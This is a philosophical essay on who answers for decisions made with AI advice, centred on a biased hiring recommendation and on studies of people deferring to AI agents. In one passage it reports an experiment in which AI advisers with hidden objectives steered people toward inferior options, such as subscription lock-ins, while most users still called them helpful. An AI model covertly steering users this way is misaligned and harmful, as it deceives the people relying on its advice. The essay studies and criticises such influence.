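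The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives the result they want. The delay is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 72 points, but it is another reason to be careful with the smaller effects. The trial also used a single task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. An expert in agricultural economics might have had firmer views about how to measure productivity.

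### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the researchers asked each analyst why they had chosen one option over the other. The analysts could not look back at their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident as those who had departed from it at least once, averaging 71 and 73 out of 100.

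An analyst's not mentioning the agent is weaker evidence of self-deception than it may seem. Analysts were asked why they chose an option, and someone convinced by an argument would naturally give the argument without saying where it came from. The 52% were also rating the recommendation, where the agent's direct influence was weakest. Still, Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, rightly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not reveal how much it influenced them. People also misjudge what influences their choices when no machine is involved, so there was little reason to expect better here.

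IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect. Iqbal's *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a study of 20 professionals who used an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output. The two findings are compatible. Expertise helps people spot invalid work, but neither option in the farming trial was invalid, so experts had no mistakes to find.

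People may follow an adviser even towards a plainly worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options in everyday decisions before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, such as a product that locked the buyer into a subscription. These advisers raised the odds of preferring an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial decisions, 87% of the people who used one version of these advisers and 79% of those who used the other still called it helpful.

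In the farming trial, six of the 11 analysts who worked without an agent made serious errors of method or coding, compared with three of the 50 who used one. Those working alone were also slower, with a median time of 90 minutes against 65. But they chose to work alone rather than being assigned at random, so they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. The group was also so small that one more or one fewer analyst making a serious error would change its error rate by nine percentage points. The comparison makes it plausible that the agent prevented mistakes, but does not show how many.

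### Persuasion and ownership

People who follow an argument usually still make their own decision. A doctor who changes a prescription after a colleague points out a dangerous interaction has made her own decision, because she could assess the colleague's reason and it convinced her. The agent in the trial also offered honest reasons about the case, so perhaps the analysts recognised good arguments.

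The coin makes this hard to accept for most of the choices. The analysts would usually have adopted the opposite option if the agent had argued for it, whereas the doctor would not have been equally convinced by an argument for keeping the dangerous combination. The analysts may have been right that the agent's argument was good, but they needed to compare the two options, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other one.

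This is a difficulty for Zeiser, who hopes that answerability can guarantee attributability, on the grounds that anyone who can justify a decision must have grasped the values behind it. The analysts could justify their choices with reasons about the case, which Herbert cannot do for April. But a coin had decided most of those choices. Shoemaker sets a higher standard for answerability, which requires a reason for choosing one option *over the other*, and many analysts seem to have lacked one.

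Turner suggests a test that comes close to this standard. Before putting his name on an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how the conclusion might change under the alternatives. An analyst who could do this might have found that the service passed the board's threshold on one measure of productivity and failed on the other. Statistical skill would not have shown which measure the cooperative should care about. The analyst could then have chosen one knowing that the choice was open or, better, asked the board, which had not defined "productivity".

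Human colleagues also influence each other, and KIberblick compares the result to anchoring, the tendency of a first suggestion to pull later judgements towards it. The trial had no group with a human adviser, so it cannot show whether an agent is more persuasive than a confident colleague. The larger difference may be that colleagues disagree with one another. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts at a hundred organisations could each regard a conclusion as their own and take the others' agreement as independent support, when all had followed the agent's default.

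KIberblick recommends that people write down which way they lean before they consult an agent. The 38 earlier preferences suggest that this would not stop many of them from changing their minds, but it would at least let them see that they had. If Herbert had noted that April looked like a strong candidate before he opened the recommendation, he could still have deferred to the system, but he would have known that he was setting aside his own judgement.

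## Taking responsibility for what one could not justify

People sometimes say they take responsibility for a decision that they signed but that was only partly their own and that they cannot justify. Politicians and executives say this so often that it can sound like a way of ending a conversation. Someone who means it commits to answering for the decision and making amends, whether or not anyone could fairly blame them. Once the bias comes to light, Herbert can decide what to do for April, even though he can't change what he knew when he rejected her.

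### Regret without fault

Much of the modern discussion starts from Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. In *Moral Luck* (1981), Williams observed that the driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one in the cab with him. A spectator wishes the accident had not happened, while the driver wishes he had not been the one who did it, a feeling Williams called agent-regret. His friends will rightly tell him that he could not have helped it, but they might think less of him if he agreed too quickly.

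Williams also offered a test of what a person's regret is about. The driver can ask whether he would still feel that he had something to do if he knew an insurer had already compensated the family. If he would, his regret concerns his own part in the death. If the compensation would end his unease, he was only worried that the family might have to bear the cost. Herbert could ask himself the same question if his company's lawyers offered April a settlement.

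Williams was mainly describing what people feel. Susan Wolf drew a moral conclusion in *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001), using two drivers who both neglect to check their brakes. One kills a child, and the other happens not to meet one. They are equally at fault, yet people would be appalled if the first driver carried on as calmly as the second. Wolf thinks this reaction points to an unnamed virtue, a willingness to answer for the effects of one's acts, even some that an impartial observer would not hold against one. She compares it to generosity, since a generous person also does more than justice requires. The comparison is imperfect, because a stranger who paid for the child's funeral would be generous, whereas the driver would be paying because of what he had done.

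A sceptic could explain much of this without a special virtue. A driver who immediately dismisses the accident has not asked whether he could have driven more carefully, and he makes it harder for anyone else to find out. Similarly, a recruiter who blames the system and moves on is unlikely to look for other applicants who were wronged. But this explanation does not cover cases in which the facts are already known. Kiener argues that even if the child's family knew the driver had taken every care, they would still be entitled to hear it from him.

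### Making oneself answerable

David Enoch argues in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* that some responsibility exists only because a person takes it. People can take responsibility for things such as their child's behaviour, their country's actions or the unforeseen results of their own acts, and sometimes they have a duty to. Enoch limits this to what lies in the "penumbra" of a person's agency, so nobody can take responsibility for the movements of the planets. Philosophers call such an ability a normative power. The standard example is promising, since someone who promises to help a friend move house creates a duty that may not have existed before.

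*Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (Kiener 2022) applies the idea to harm caused by AI. Kiener assumes for the sake of argument that such harm can leave a responsibility gap, and asks whether someone could fill it by declaring that they take responsibility. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior military commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons did under her command. Kiener objects that blame requires fault, so volunteering cannot make it fitting to blame a commander who was not at fault. If she was at fault, people can blame her whether or not she volunteered. By the same argument, Herbert cannot make himself blameworthy for discriminating against April.

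Kiener thinks that Herbert could still make himself answerable, which for Kiener means having a duty to explain himself and respond to the person harmed. This is a stronger notion of answerability than the one that requires only that April's question be appropriate to ask.

The main argument for this power comes from David Owens's account of promising. Owens holds that promises bind because people benefit from having authority over what others owe them. Someone who receives a promise can insist on it or release the other person from it. Kiener argues that victims have a similar interest. It matters to them that someone *owes* them an explanation rather than just offering one, because the obligation marks what happened as more than a misfortune or an insurance claim. Being able to insist on the explanation or waive it also gives them a say in what happens next.

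Kiener argues that without a declaration, the victim's need usually creates only a vague duty for whoever is able to help. A declaration gives the victim a particular person to turn to, much as a friend's promise to help with a move makes a general willingness to help definite.

A deeper objection is that people cannot become responsible just by saying so. Oimann and Tollon (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, describe a disagreement that helps explain why this seems obvious to some philosophers and not to others. On one view, people are responsible because of facts about their control and knowledge, and others should hold them responsible only when those facts are in place. On the other view, which goes back to P. F. Strawson, being responsible depends on the practice of holding people responsible. A declaration can hardly change facts about past control, but it can easily have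 a role in a practice. Kiener claims only that people can give themselves certain duties, which is modest enough for both sides to consider. A sceptic might ask why anyone should call these duties responsibility. Kiener points out that a genuine apology admits responsibility, whereas a bystander can only express regret. But this assumes that a declaration can create the responsibility that an apology admits, which the sceptic doubts.

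Kiener restricts the power to take responsibility to people who took part in developing or using the system. A stranger who claimed responsibility might insult the victim or draw attention away from the people who ought to come forward. Taking responsibility is most valuable when it comes from someone who was close to the harm and whose contribution mattered. These considerations can favour different people, since Herbert was closest to April but the engineers who trained the system contributed more to the bias. Coming forward is usually optional, though Kiener thinks it can be a duty when the harm is severe and nobody else could do it meaningfully.

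### Too many people to ask

In 2024 Kiener stopped assuming that there was a gap. On his later theory, people can be answerable without being at fault, as the lorry driver is. If that is right, Herbert owes April an answer even before he declares anything, and so do many other people.

Kiener illustrates this with a self-driving car. Carol designed its software to speed up when the road looks clear, and it mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. Likewise, if two assassins shot someone who would have survived either bullet alone, each would have to answer for the death, not just for a wound. Each person's share of responsibility does not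 shrink as more people become involved. A small contribution may weaken someone's duty to answer, or make it sensible to approach others first, but it does not remove the duty.

In April's case, the people who owe an answer could include Herbert, the engineers, the accreditors and the managers who bought the system. Kiener calls this an abundance of responsibility and thinks it creates a dilemma. Nobody can question everyone who contributed, but it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out one of them. Someone who takes responsibility offers a way out by giving others permission to single them out.

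Singling Herbert out is less obviously unjust than Kiener suggests. If he owes April a full answer no matter how many others owe her one, she asks nothing extra of him by going to him alone. Similarly, when several people are jointly and severally liable for a debt, the creditor can collect the whole amount from any of them. Singling Herbert out becomes unjust if he loses his job or reputation for answering while the others carry on as before. His permission would then matter, but only if he gave it freely.

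### What Herbert would owe April

Herbert would first owe April an account. He should tell her that a system recommended against her and that he followed the recommendation without rereading her file. He should also explain what he had done to check that the system was reliable, what has since come to light, and what he still does not know. People easily come up with reasons that played no part in their decisions, so he should not search her application for a weakness and present it as the reason she failed.

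An apology from Herbert should name something he did. "I'm sorry the system treated you unfairly" leaves him out. He can apologise for turning her down on advice he had not compared with her record, without pretending that he chose to discriminate.

Repair depends more on circumstances. If the post is still open, he can consider her for it again. If someone else has it, he might be able to offer her an interview for the next one, but any compensation would have to come from the company. He should also find out how the rejection has affected her, since one of the duties Kiener lists is following up on the harmed person's well-being.

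Finally, he would have to change how he works. Vallor and Vierkant would especially stress this, because they think the point of holding people responsible is to improve what they do in future. Herbert could form a view of each file before opening the recommendation, and ask the supplier to test whether changing an applicant's race changes the result. He should also review earlier rejections, because April is unlikely to be the only person affected.

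April may not want all of this, since some people would find a personal apology from Herbert unwelcome. He owes the apology to her, so she can release him from it, but she can't release him from what he owes the other applicants.

### Responsibility without power, and volunteers who had no choice

*Responsibility beyond Control* argues that people can take forward-looking responsibility, which concerns what happens from now on, for things that are still beyond their control. A promise to change things means little from someone with no power to change them, such as a hospital receptionist who takes responsibility for the waiting list, but the argument is plausible when people have a realistic way of gaining control. A new head teacher, for example, can take responsibility for a failing school long before she is able to improve it. Her undertaking commits her to seeking the staff and money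 she needs, and if the governors refuse, she should say so openly instead of repeating the undertaking every year.

Herbert's position is similar if the company decides which software he uses. He can press for an investigation and refuse to sign further rejections until there has been one. If that fails, he can at least tell April who has the power to help her. If he kept accepting responsibility after that without doing anything more, it would mainly benefit the company.

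A company might even prefer a volunteer with little power, since losing such a person would do it little harm. A junior recruiter whose contract says she takes full responsibility for every decision has not really volunteered, and a promise made under threat does not normally bind. Kiener would still let employers make answerability a condition of some jobs, on the grounds that having to explain oneself is a much lighter burden than accepting blame without fault. In practice the two are hard to separate, because the public usually blames the person who comes forward to explain. It helps that, in Kiener's view, the managers and the supplier still owe just as much after Herbert comes forward. Employers who want someone to be answerable should give that person the time, information and authority to do it properly.

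### An apology does not supply a reason

Even a sincere and powerful Herbert could not tell April what was wrong with her application. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, treats this as a failure of responsibility itself. She argues that when people act in ways that affect others, they implicitly claim that the act is justified, and that being responsible includes supporting this claim with reasons those affected can understand. If nobody can understand how a system reached its conclusion, a human in the loop can't justify the result and can at best explain why people used the system.

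Kiener would reply that the lorry driver can answer for the death with very little explanation. But the driver never decided anything about the child. Herbert used his authority to turn April down, and a deliberate rejection calls for justification in a way that an accident does not.

Another difference is that the driver knows at once that he has done harm, whereas Herbert finds out only because someone discovers the bias. Many rejected applicants never learn whether the advice against them was mistaken, and neither do the recruiters who followed it. The recruiters may then have no known error to apologise for, but the applicants still want to know why they failed.

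The most fitting repair may therefore be a new decision that someone can give reasons for. If Herbert reads April's file, compares her with the other candidates and reaches his own conclusion, he can tell her his reasons. They will not explain the original rejection, and he should not pretend that they do, but she will have had the consideration she missed. This takes the time that the company hoped the system would save.

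Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that even a correct decision can fail to respect the person it affects. When the decision is, for example, a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, she thinks that someone who appreciates what it means for that person's life should make and communicate it. Otherwise the person does not receive what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect everyone is due simply as a moral agent, whatever their merits. To show this respect, a judge has to endorse the sentence for this defendant, knowing what it will do to them, rather than merely report a system's output. Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones.

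Susienka also thinks people lose something when they hand over their decisions. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to an actual defendant has occasion to ask whether the law is good, and people who stop making such decisions may stop asking.

Most defendants would presumably prefer the right sentence from an indifferent judge to the wrong one from a judge who agonised over it. Susienka can accept this, since she claims that people are owed more than accuracy. It is harder to see how a judge could endorse a defendant's sentence without knowing what supports it. A judge who knows only that the system is usually right can feel the gravity of a life sentence, but has endorsed the system's reliability and nothing about the defendant. Bearing the weight of a decision therefore seems to require some engagement with the case. Susienka herself doubts that a human signature is enough, partly because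 people under pressure to conform will rarely override the system.

### One wrong refusal and four thousand

An official at a benefits office learns that she refused a man's disability benefit because of an error in a system's advice. She can call him, explain what happened, apologise, arrange the missing payments and handle the next file differently. One person can do all this and also show him the kind of respect Susienka describes.

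If the same error led to 4,000 refusals and the head of the agency took responsibility for all of them, speaking to each person for half an hour would take 2,000 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A public statement would reach everyone at once but would not acknowledge anyone in particular. The agency may not know whom to contact, since a wrong refusal can look just like a right one until someone rereads the file.

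However, the head, unlike the official, can suspend the system and reopen refusals without waiting for people to appeal. If the agency had a list of the 4,000 files, 50 caseworkers spending half an hour on each file could review them all in a 40-hour week. Taking responsibility on this scale mostly means organising other people to answer for individual cases. A head who announces that they take responsibility but provides no staff or money for the work has taken on very little of it.

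The number of errors also makes it harder to believe that nobody was at fault. A single wrong refusal may be bad luck, like the lorry driver's accident. But by the time the same mistake has happened thousands of times, someone has probably received complaints or seen figures that should have revealed it. Kiener accepts that blame may be appropriate if people's answers reveal a fault. An inquiry should therefore follow the head's declaration, which would do harm if people took it as settling the matter.

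Buddeberg would extend responsibility beyond the agency. She draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's work on sweatshop exploitation. Punishing a factory owner does not end the exploitation, because buyers, competitors and governments help sustain it, and each can plead ignorance, orders or lack of power. Young concluded that everyone who takes part in an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, in proportion to their position and power. This includes the victims, who often know most about what is wrong. Buddeberg adds Karl-Otto Apel's idea that people share a prior responsibility for noticing problems and making sure someone deals with them. At the benefits office, caseworkers could report refusals that look odd, claimants could compare their letters, and legislators could ask who checks the system.

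This is a better response to a pattern of error than waiting for one person to come forward. But a claimant can't question a whole society, and when everyone shares a duty, each person can easily leave it to the others. Buddeberg does not intend shared responsibility to replace individual responsibility, and the man who lost his benefit still needs a named official to reopen his file.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang and colleagues consider a radiologist who defers to an opaque system. They argue that a smaller group, made up of the key parties, should jointly assume responsibility for any gap that results. As *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans* explains, these parties can include both developers and clinicians. A patient would then have several people to approach, though the group would still need to agree on who speaks to the patient first.

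### When nobody should take responsibility

All these proposals assume that it is better for someone to take responsibility than for nobody to. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, disagrees about what he calls tragic choices, in which moral duties conflict and every option leaves one of them unmet. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it faces such a choice. Whoever decides may feel guilty for years, and others may blame them, although no option would have avoided the loss.

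Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People can convince themselves that it is not tragic, hand it to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the consequences. Handing it to another person may only move the distress, as when social media companies pay moderators to look at traumatic material so that users do not have to. Present-day machines seem to suffer no such distress, so delegating the choice to one could spare everyone, but only if people do not then look for a human to hold responsible. Danaher would welcome a responsibility gap in these cases.

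Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision remain responsible for it. If hospital managers let a system divide their budget among treatments, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating a tragic choice can be blameless even when making it could not be, and that people should expect less responsibility for tragic choices. This reply is persuasive about guilt and blame but less so about answerability, because a family who ask why their father did not get the ventilator may simply want to know how the hospital decided.

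A lottery could also spare the doctor. Danaher accepts lotteries when the claims are evenly balanced, but thinks some allocations require weighing more considerations than people can manage. Even so, a doctor can easily explain a lottery to the person who loses, which is an advantage over an opaque system.

Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices and to reliable systems that take account of the conflicting duties. April's rejection falls outside these limits because treating her fairly did not conflict with any other duty. An official's mistaken refusal of a benefit falls outside them for the same reason. Danaher also warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

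Decision support would lose most of the advantage Danaher describes, even for tragic choices. A doctor who has to approve the system's recommendation about who gets the ventilator still has the distress of deciding, and the family still has someone to blame. She may also find the choice harder to live with if she can't tell why the system recommended one patient over another. A hospital might do better to let its doctors decide and support them afterwards, or to adopt a published rule that does not need a doctor's signature.

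## How an explanation could restore responsibility

Suppose April's rejection had come with an explanation of why the system ranked her low. Baum and colleagues, who introduced her case, argue that such an explanation is often the best way to ensure that somebody is responsible for a decision made on a machine's advice. By "responsible" they mean accountable, so that April could fittingly blame Herbert as well as question him.

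They begin by arguing that, without a human in the loop, April could blame only the people who built, accredited or bought the system. Those people may be blameless because they could not have foreseen this particular result. Herbert at least sees the recommendation while there is still time to find out what is wrong with it.

Baum and colleagues also explain why it matters that somebody is responsible. A recruiter who risks blame has a reason to be careful, but if only the developer could be at fault, recruiters at every company using the system could follow it carelessly. They also compare April with Berta, a victim of a natural disaster. Berta has nobody to blame, but people built and used the system that harmed April, so it seems April should be able to hold one of them to account.

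The comparison makes April's wish reasonable, but a victim's need for someone to blame cannot make an innocent person guilty. At most, that need shows that companies should arrange their decisions beforehand so that somebody will meet the conditions for responsibility. Baum and colleagues allow exceptions. They would accept a responsibility gap for self-driving cars if the cars proved clearly better than human drivers and there were no time to hand control to a person with an explanation. They also think film recommendations matter too little to justify the effort.

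### Knowing that a rejection is discrimination

Without an explanation, Herbert is not accountable for discriminating against April, because he could know only that he was rejecting her. An explanation could make him accountable. If it revealed that the system had marked April down for being a Black woman, Herbert would know that rejecting her on that basis was discrimination. More often, a biased system relies on proxies, such as an applicant's college, hobbies or postcode. Herbert might recognise April's college as historically Black and her neighbourhood as mostly Black. He could then check how the system had rated other applicants with similar records. He might still not be sure, but he would know that following the advice could well be discriminatory.

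In this argument, an explanation restores responsibility by removing an excuse. If Herbert read the explanation and rejected April anyway, she could fittingly blame him. It would be better for her if he read it and kept considering her, leaving her nothing to blame him for.

### When Herbert and the system disagree

Baum and colleagues' second argument uses a version of the story in which Herbert reads the top ten applications himself and puts April among the best three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. These are good but not conclusive reasons for his choice. The system puts her in the top ten but leaves her off its list of three.

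The system may be biased or faulty, in which case Herbert should trust his own assessment. Or it may have found something he missed, for instance that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation he can't tell which is true, so Baum and colleagues conclude that either choice would be arbitrary. He could not even sabotage the company reliably, because he would not know whether including April would help or harm it. Baum and colleagues infer that he is not directly responsible for whichever choice he makes.

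Herbert could compare his track record with the system's. Baum and colleagues concede that this helps when the records are known and one is better. But it is hard to measure how often anyone has picked the best applicant, and the records may be equal. If Herbert and the system were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, each would be right in half of their disagreements.

Even so, a person can be responsible for an arbitrary choice. If a pharmacist can't tell which of two doses a smudged prescription calls for and picks one, she is responsible for guessing when she could have rung the doctor. Herbert also knows that he doesn't know, and he could interview April or ask a colleague to read her file. The argument may excuse him for wronging her, since he couldn't tell that he was doing so, but not for taking the risk if he could reasonably have avoided it.

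Baum and colleagues add that the cases that count are those where the advice disagrees with Herbert, because advice that confirms what he already thinks is pointless. They are right that advice can correct a mistake only when it differs from what the person already thinks. But calling agreement pointless goes too far, since independent agreement adds confidence, which can matter a great deal to a doctor deciding whether to start a risky treatment.

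To settle a disagreement, Herbert would need a "reason explanation", which sets out the considerations behind the advice, whether each counted for or against April, and how much. "Reason" is used loosely here for information that played a certain part in producing the output, and does not imply that the system is aware of anything. Herbert could then see whether the disagreement was about the facts, such as how many years April had worked, or about what the facts implied.

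In their example of the second kind, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system gives April no credit for Yale and counts the bribe against her as evidence of poor character. Herbert, in this version a man of low morals, agrees that Yale should earn her no credit but thinks a rich and well-connected family would be good for the company. If he could see how the system had treated the bribe, he would know what he was choosing and be responsible for it, whether or not he changed his mind.

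### Four explanations of one rejection

Software can produce several kinds of explanation, and they would help Herbert in different ways. Suppose the system gives April 74 points and the third-placed applicant 79, so April misses the shortlist. Herbert might see any of the following:

| Kind of explanation | What Herbert would read |
|---|---|
| Weights on features | Average applicant: 60. Experience +12, grades +8, foreign language +4, college −6, postcode −4. Total: 74. |
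| Smallest change | If this applicant had attended the state university, she would have scored 80 and made the shortlist. |
| Similar past cases | Of the five past applicants most like this one, the company rejected four. The fifth left after ten months. |
| Written rationale | Strong record, but people with this combination of qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. |

The weights identify a cause if the explanation is faithful. One common method, LIME, builds a simple model that behaves like the original system for applications close to April's, and shows which features matter most in the simple model. Here only the college and the postcode lowered her score. That tells Herbert why she missed the shortlist but gives him no reason to reject her, and it should make him suspicious. Baum and colleagues mention an image classifier that labels an animal a wolf because there is snow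 in the picture. Snow is obviously a bad reason to call an animal a wolf. It is harder to tell whether a college is a bad reason to reject someone, because where they studied can be evidence of how well they were taught.

A counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change that would have altered the result, also identifies a cause. It shows that the college made the difference, given everything else in the application. But if each year of experience is worth two points, three more years would also have brought April to 80. A supplier could show Herbert only the explanation about experience, which is equally true and gives him no reason for suspicion. Counterfactuals can also leave it unclear how a fact affected the result. If Herbert learned only that April would have been shortlisted without the bribe, he could not tell whether the system had counted the bribe against her or had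 only stopped giving her credit for Yale.

Herbert might ask what would have happened if April had been white. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, warn that such questions can depend on an incoherent idea of race, because it may not be possible to change a person's race and leave the rest of their life the same. If April's college and postcode stay the same, she still scores 74 as a white applicant, and race seems to make no difference. If they change too, she may score 84. A company that tested for bias by changing only the race on each application would therefore miss this bias.

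Similar past cases don't give Herbert a cause, and by themselves they don't give him a reason. Previous recruiters may have turned those four people down out of prejudice, and he does not know how they resembled April. The list would give him grounds for suspicion if he found that white applicants with the same qualifications had done better. The employee who left after ten months points to a possible reason about the case, but one person is very weak evidence.

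Only the written rationale gives Herbert a reason to reject April. He can check it against the company's records, and if people like her really do leave early, that counts against appointing her, even if it did not affect her score. But a rationale can be true and still conceal discrimination. If the shortlisted applicants have the same combination of qualifications, Herbert would be rejecting April for something he had overlooked in the others. He should apply the reason to all of them before he relies on it.

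### Explanations for the people affected

So far, the explanation has been for Herbert. Coeckelbergh's *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019) argues that April's claim to one is at least as important. Coeckelbergh begins with Aristotle, who held that to be responsible, people must know what they are doing, including what instrument they are using. A judge who relies on a risk score without knowing how the system arrived at it lacks this knowledge. But people are also responsible *to* someone. Coeckelbergh calls those affected by a decision "responsibility patients" and argues that they can rightly demand reasons for it.

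On this view, people should do the explaining. Information about how a system works is useful because it helps someone like Herbert answer someone like April, and he only needs to understand the system well enough to do that. Coeckelbergh does not expect a complete list of causes, because people never give one another such a list. They select what the other person wants and needs to know. Coeckelbergh suggests asking those affected what kind of explanation would help them.

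*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which people judged the justice of automated decisions presented with different styles of explanation. The style mattered mainly to people who had seen more than one, and the results suggested that there may be no best approach. Participants' concerns included arbitrariness, being judged by generalisations, and indignity.

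Coeckelbergh asks whether an explanation can count as a reason but does not settle the question. April's case suggests that the list of weights would not be enough. If Herbert forwarded it to her, she would learn that her college had lowered her score by six points, but not whether anyone thought it should have. To give her a reason, he would have to point to a fact that counted against her and be prepared to defend it. Taylor (2023) argues more broadly in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the moral grounds for wanting explanations often call for ones that automated systems can hardly provide.

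Coeckelbergh's argument is strong, but it supports explaining the decision more than explaining the system. Herbert would need to understand the system only if he wanted to rely on its advice instead of judging April's file himself.

### What Herbert would still need

An explanation may reveal a cause that doesn't justify the advice, such as the weights in April's case. Baum and colleagues can reply that this is still useful, because Herbert would know to disregard the advice. An explanation is less useful when it neither clearly discredits the advice nor clearly supports it. Real systems may use thousands or even millions of parameters, and Herbert could learn that dozens of small factors had each lowered April's score by a fraction of a point. Baum and colleagues suggest presenting only the most relevant considerations, as people do when they explain themselves. That would often be enough,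 but in an unusual case the factor left out might be the one that mattered. Herbert would then have little more than the system's track record to rely on.

The recruiter also needs enough background knowledge to use the explanation. If he had never heard of April's college, he would see nothing odd about it. The fault might then lie with whoever should have trained him, since a company can foresee that its recruiters need to know about proxies, even if it cannot foresee a particular bad recommendation.

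The clerk also needs time to use an explanation. If the benefits office attached one to each of the clerk's four hundred files, the clerk would still have only seventy-two seconds per file. It would be unfair to say that the clerk was in a position to know about every error just because the relevant facts were on the screen.

Finally, knowledge is of limited use to someone with no real choice. Faas and colleagues had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system left each person with one, two, four or all six of the possible actions. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. Afterwards, people with one option felt less responsible than those with two or more, and felt that they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six options.

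People can be wrong about their own responsibility, so this doesn't prove that those with one option were less responsible. But the argument for a real choice doesn't depend on how they felt. If Herbert's company forbade him to depart from the recommendations, an explanation could show him that he was about to discriminate, but it wouldn't let him keep April in the running. He could still refuse to sign, and it would be hard to excuse him if he signed without protest. The company, though, would deserve much of the blame for leaving him no other choice than to sign or refuse.

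### Where explanations might move the blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, fear that explanations could move blame away from developers. The paper mainly concerns systems that make decisions themselves and explain them afterwards. People may think a system that seems to give reasons can deserve blame. Explanations can also make the people affected seem to have been in control. If April hears that three more years of experience would have got her shortlisted, the rejection begins to sound like her own fault, although she had no influence over how the system weighed anything. Some explanations don't even help people do better next time. For example, someone refused a loan for lack of collateral can rarely get any.

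Developers have an interest in encouraging these impressions, and they choose which explanations people see. Lima and colleagues say less about users such as Herbert. They do note that a user has power over applicants but depends on the developer, and may be blamed for what is the developer's fault because the user is closer to the harm.

This last point may be the most serious one for decision support. If Baum and colleagues are right, an adequate explanation makes Herbert blameworthy when he follows biased advice. A supplier that knew about the bias could therefore attach a list of weights to each recommendation and say that Herbert had received fair warning. The explanation would then expose him to blame because it worked as its defenders intend.

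One reply is that blaming Herbert need not reduce anyone else's share of the blame. A supplier that knowingly sells a biased system is at fault even if a careful recruiter could have caught the error. In practice, though, people may stop looking for others at fault once they have blamed Herbert. To prevent this, Lima and colleagues want the law to settle in advance what developers, users and the people affected are each responsible for. They also prefer systems that people can understand from the start to opaque ones with explanations added later. Where explanations are used, they want developers to test them on the people who will receive them.

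In a later experiment, reported in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), 209 people in the United States read about an AI system that turned down a junior software developer. Some got no explanation, some read that she lacked experience, and some read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. The explanation about experience did not significantly change how much people blamed the system, its developer or the company using it. The explanation about gender increased blame for the developer and the company, but not for the system.

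These results count against both the fear that an explanation makes people blame the machine and the hope that an explanation of any kind makes it easier to hold people responsible. What the explanation revealed mattered more than whether there was one. But the story had no recruiter in Herbert's position, and the researchers did not ask participants how much they blamed the applicant, so the experiment did not test the two most worrying shifts.

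### Giving the system a different job

Many of these difficulties arise because a person has to check an output that is almost the same as the final decision. Buijsman proposes giving the system a different job, so that people can explain the decision without having to explain the system. He describes three examples:

- **Sepsis.** Instead of predicting whether a patient has sepsis, a system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would do most to reduce the uncertainty. The doctor can then explain the diagnosis from the test results.
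- **Breast screening.** In a Swedish study, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either suspected cancer, the patient went for further tests. This saved work and found more cancers.
- **Insurance claims.** A system pays claims automatically if they score high enough. An employee assesses the rest without help from AI, so there is always someone who can give reasons for a refusal.

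The system still has some influence in each of these arrangements. The sepsis system affects which evidence the doctor sees, and her test results don't show why nobody ordered a different test. Buijsman acknowledges that the arrangement assumes doctors will remain skilled at choosing tests. The insurance employee may guess that a claim arrived because it scored badly, and look harder for faults. But in each case someone can judge the evidence without having to decide whether to believe a recommendation.

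The insurance arrangement would be hard to apply at Herbert's company. Paying one claim takes nothing from the next claimant, but if the system awarded interviews automatically, it would use up places that April was competing for. The screening arrangement fits better. Herbert and the system could assess the applicants separately, and the company could interview everyone either of them favoured. April would then get an interview because Herbert rated her highly, and the company would respond to the disagreement by gathering more evidence instead of guessing who was right.

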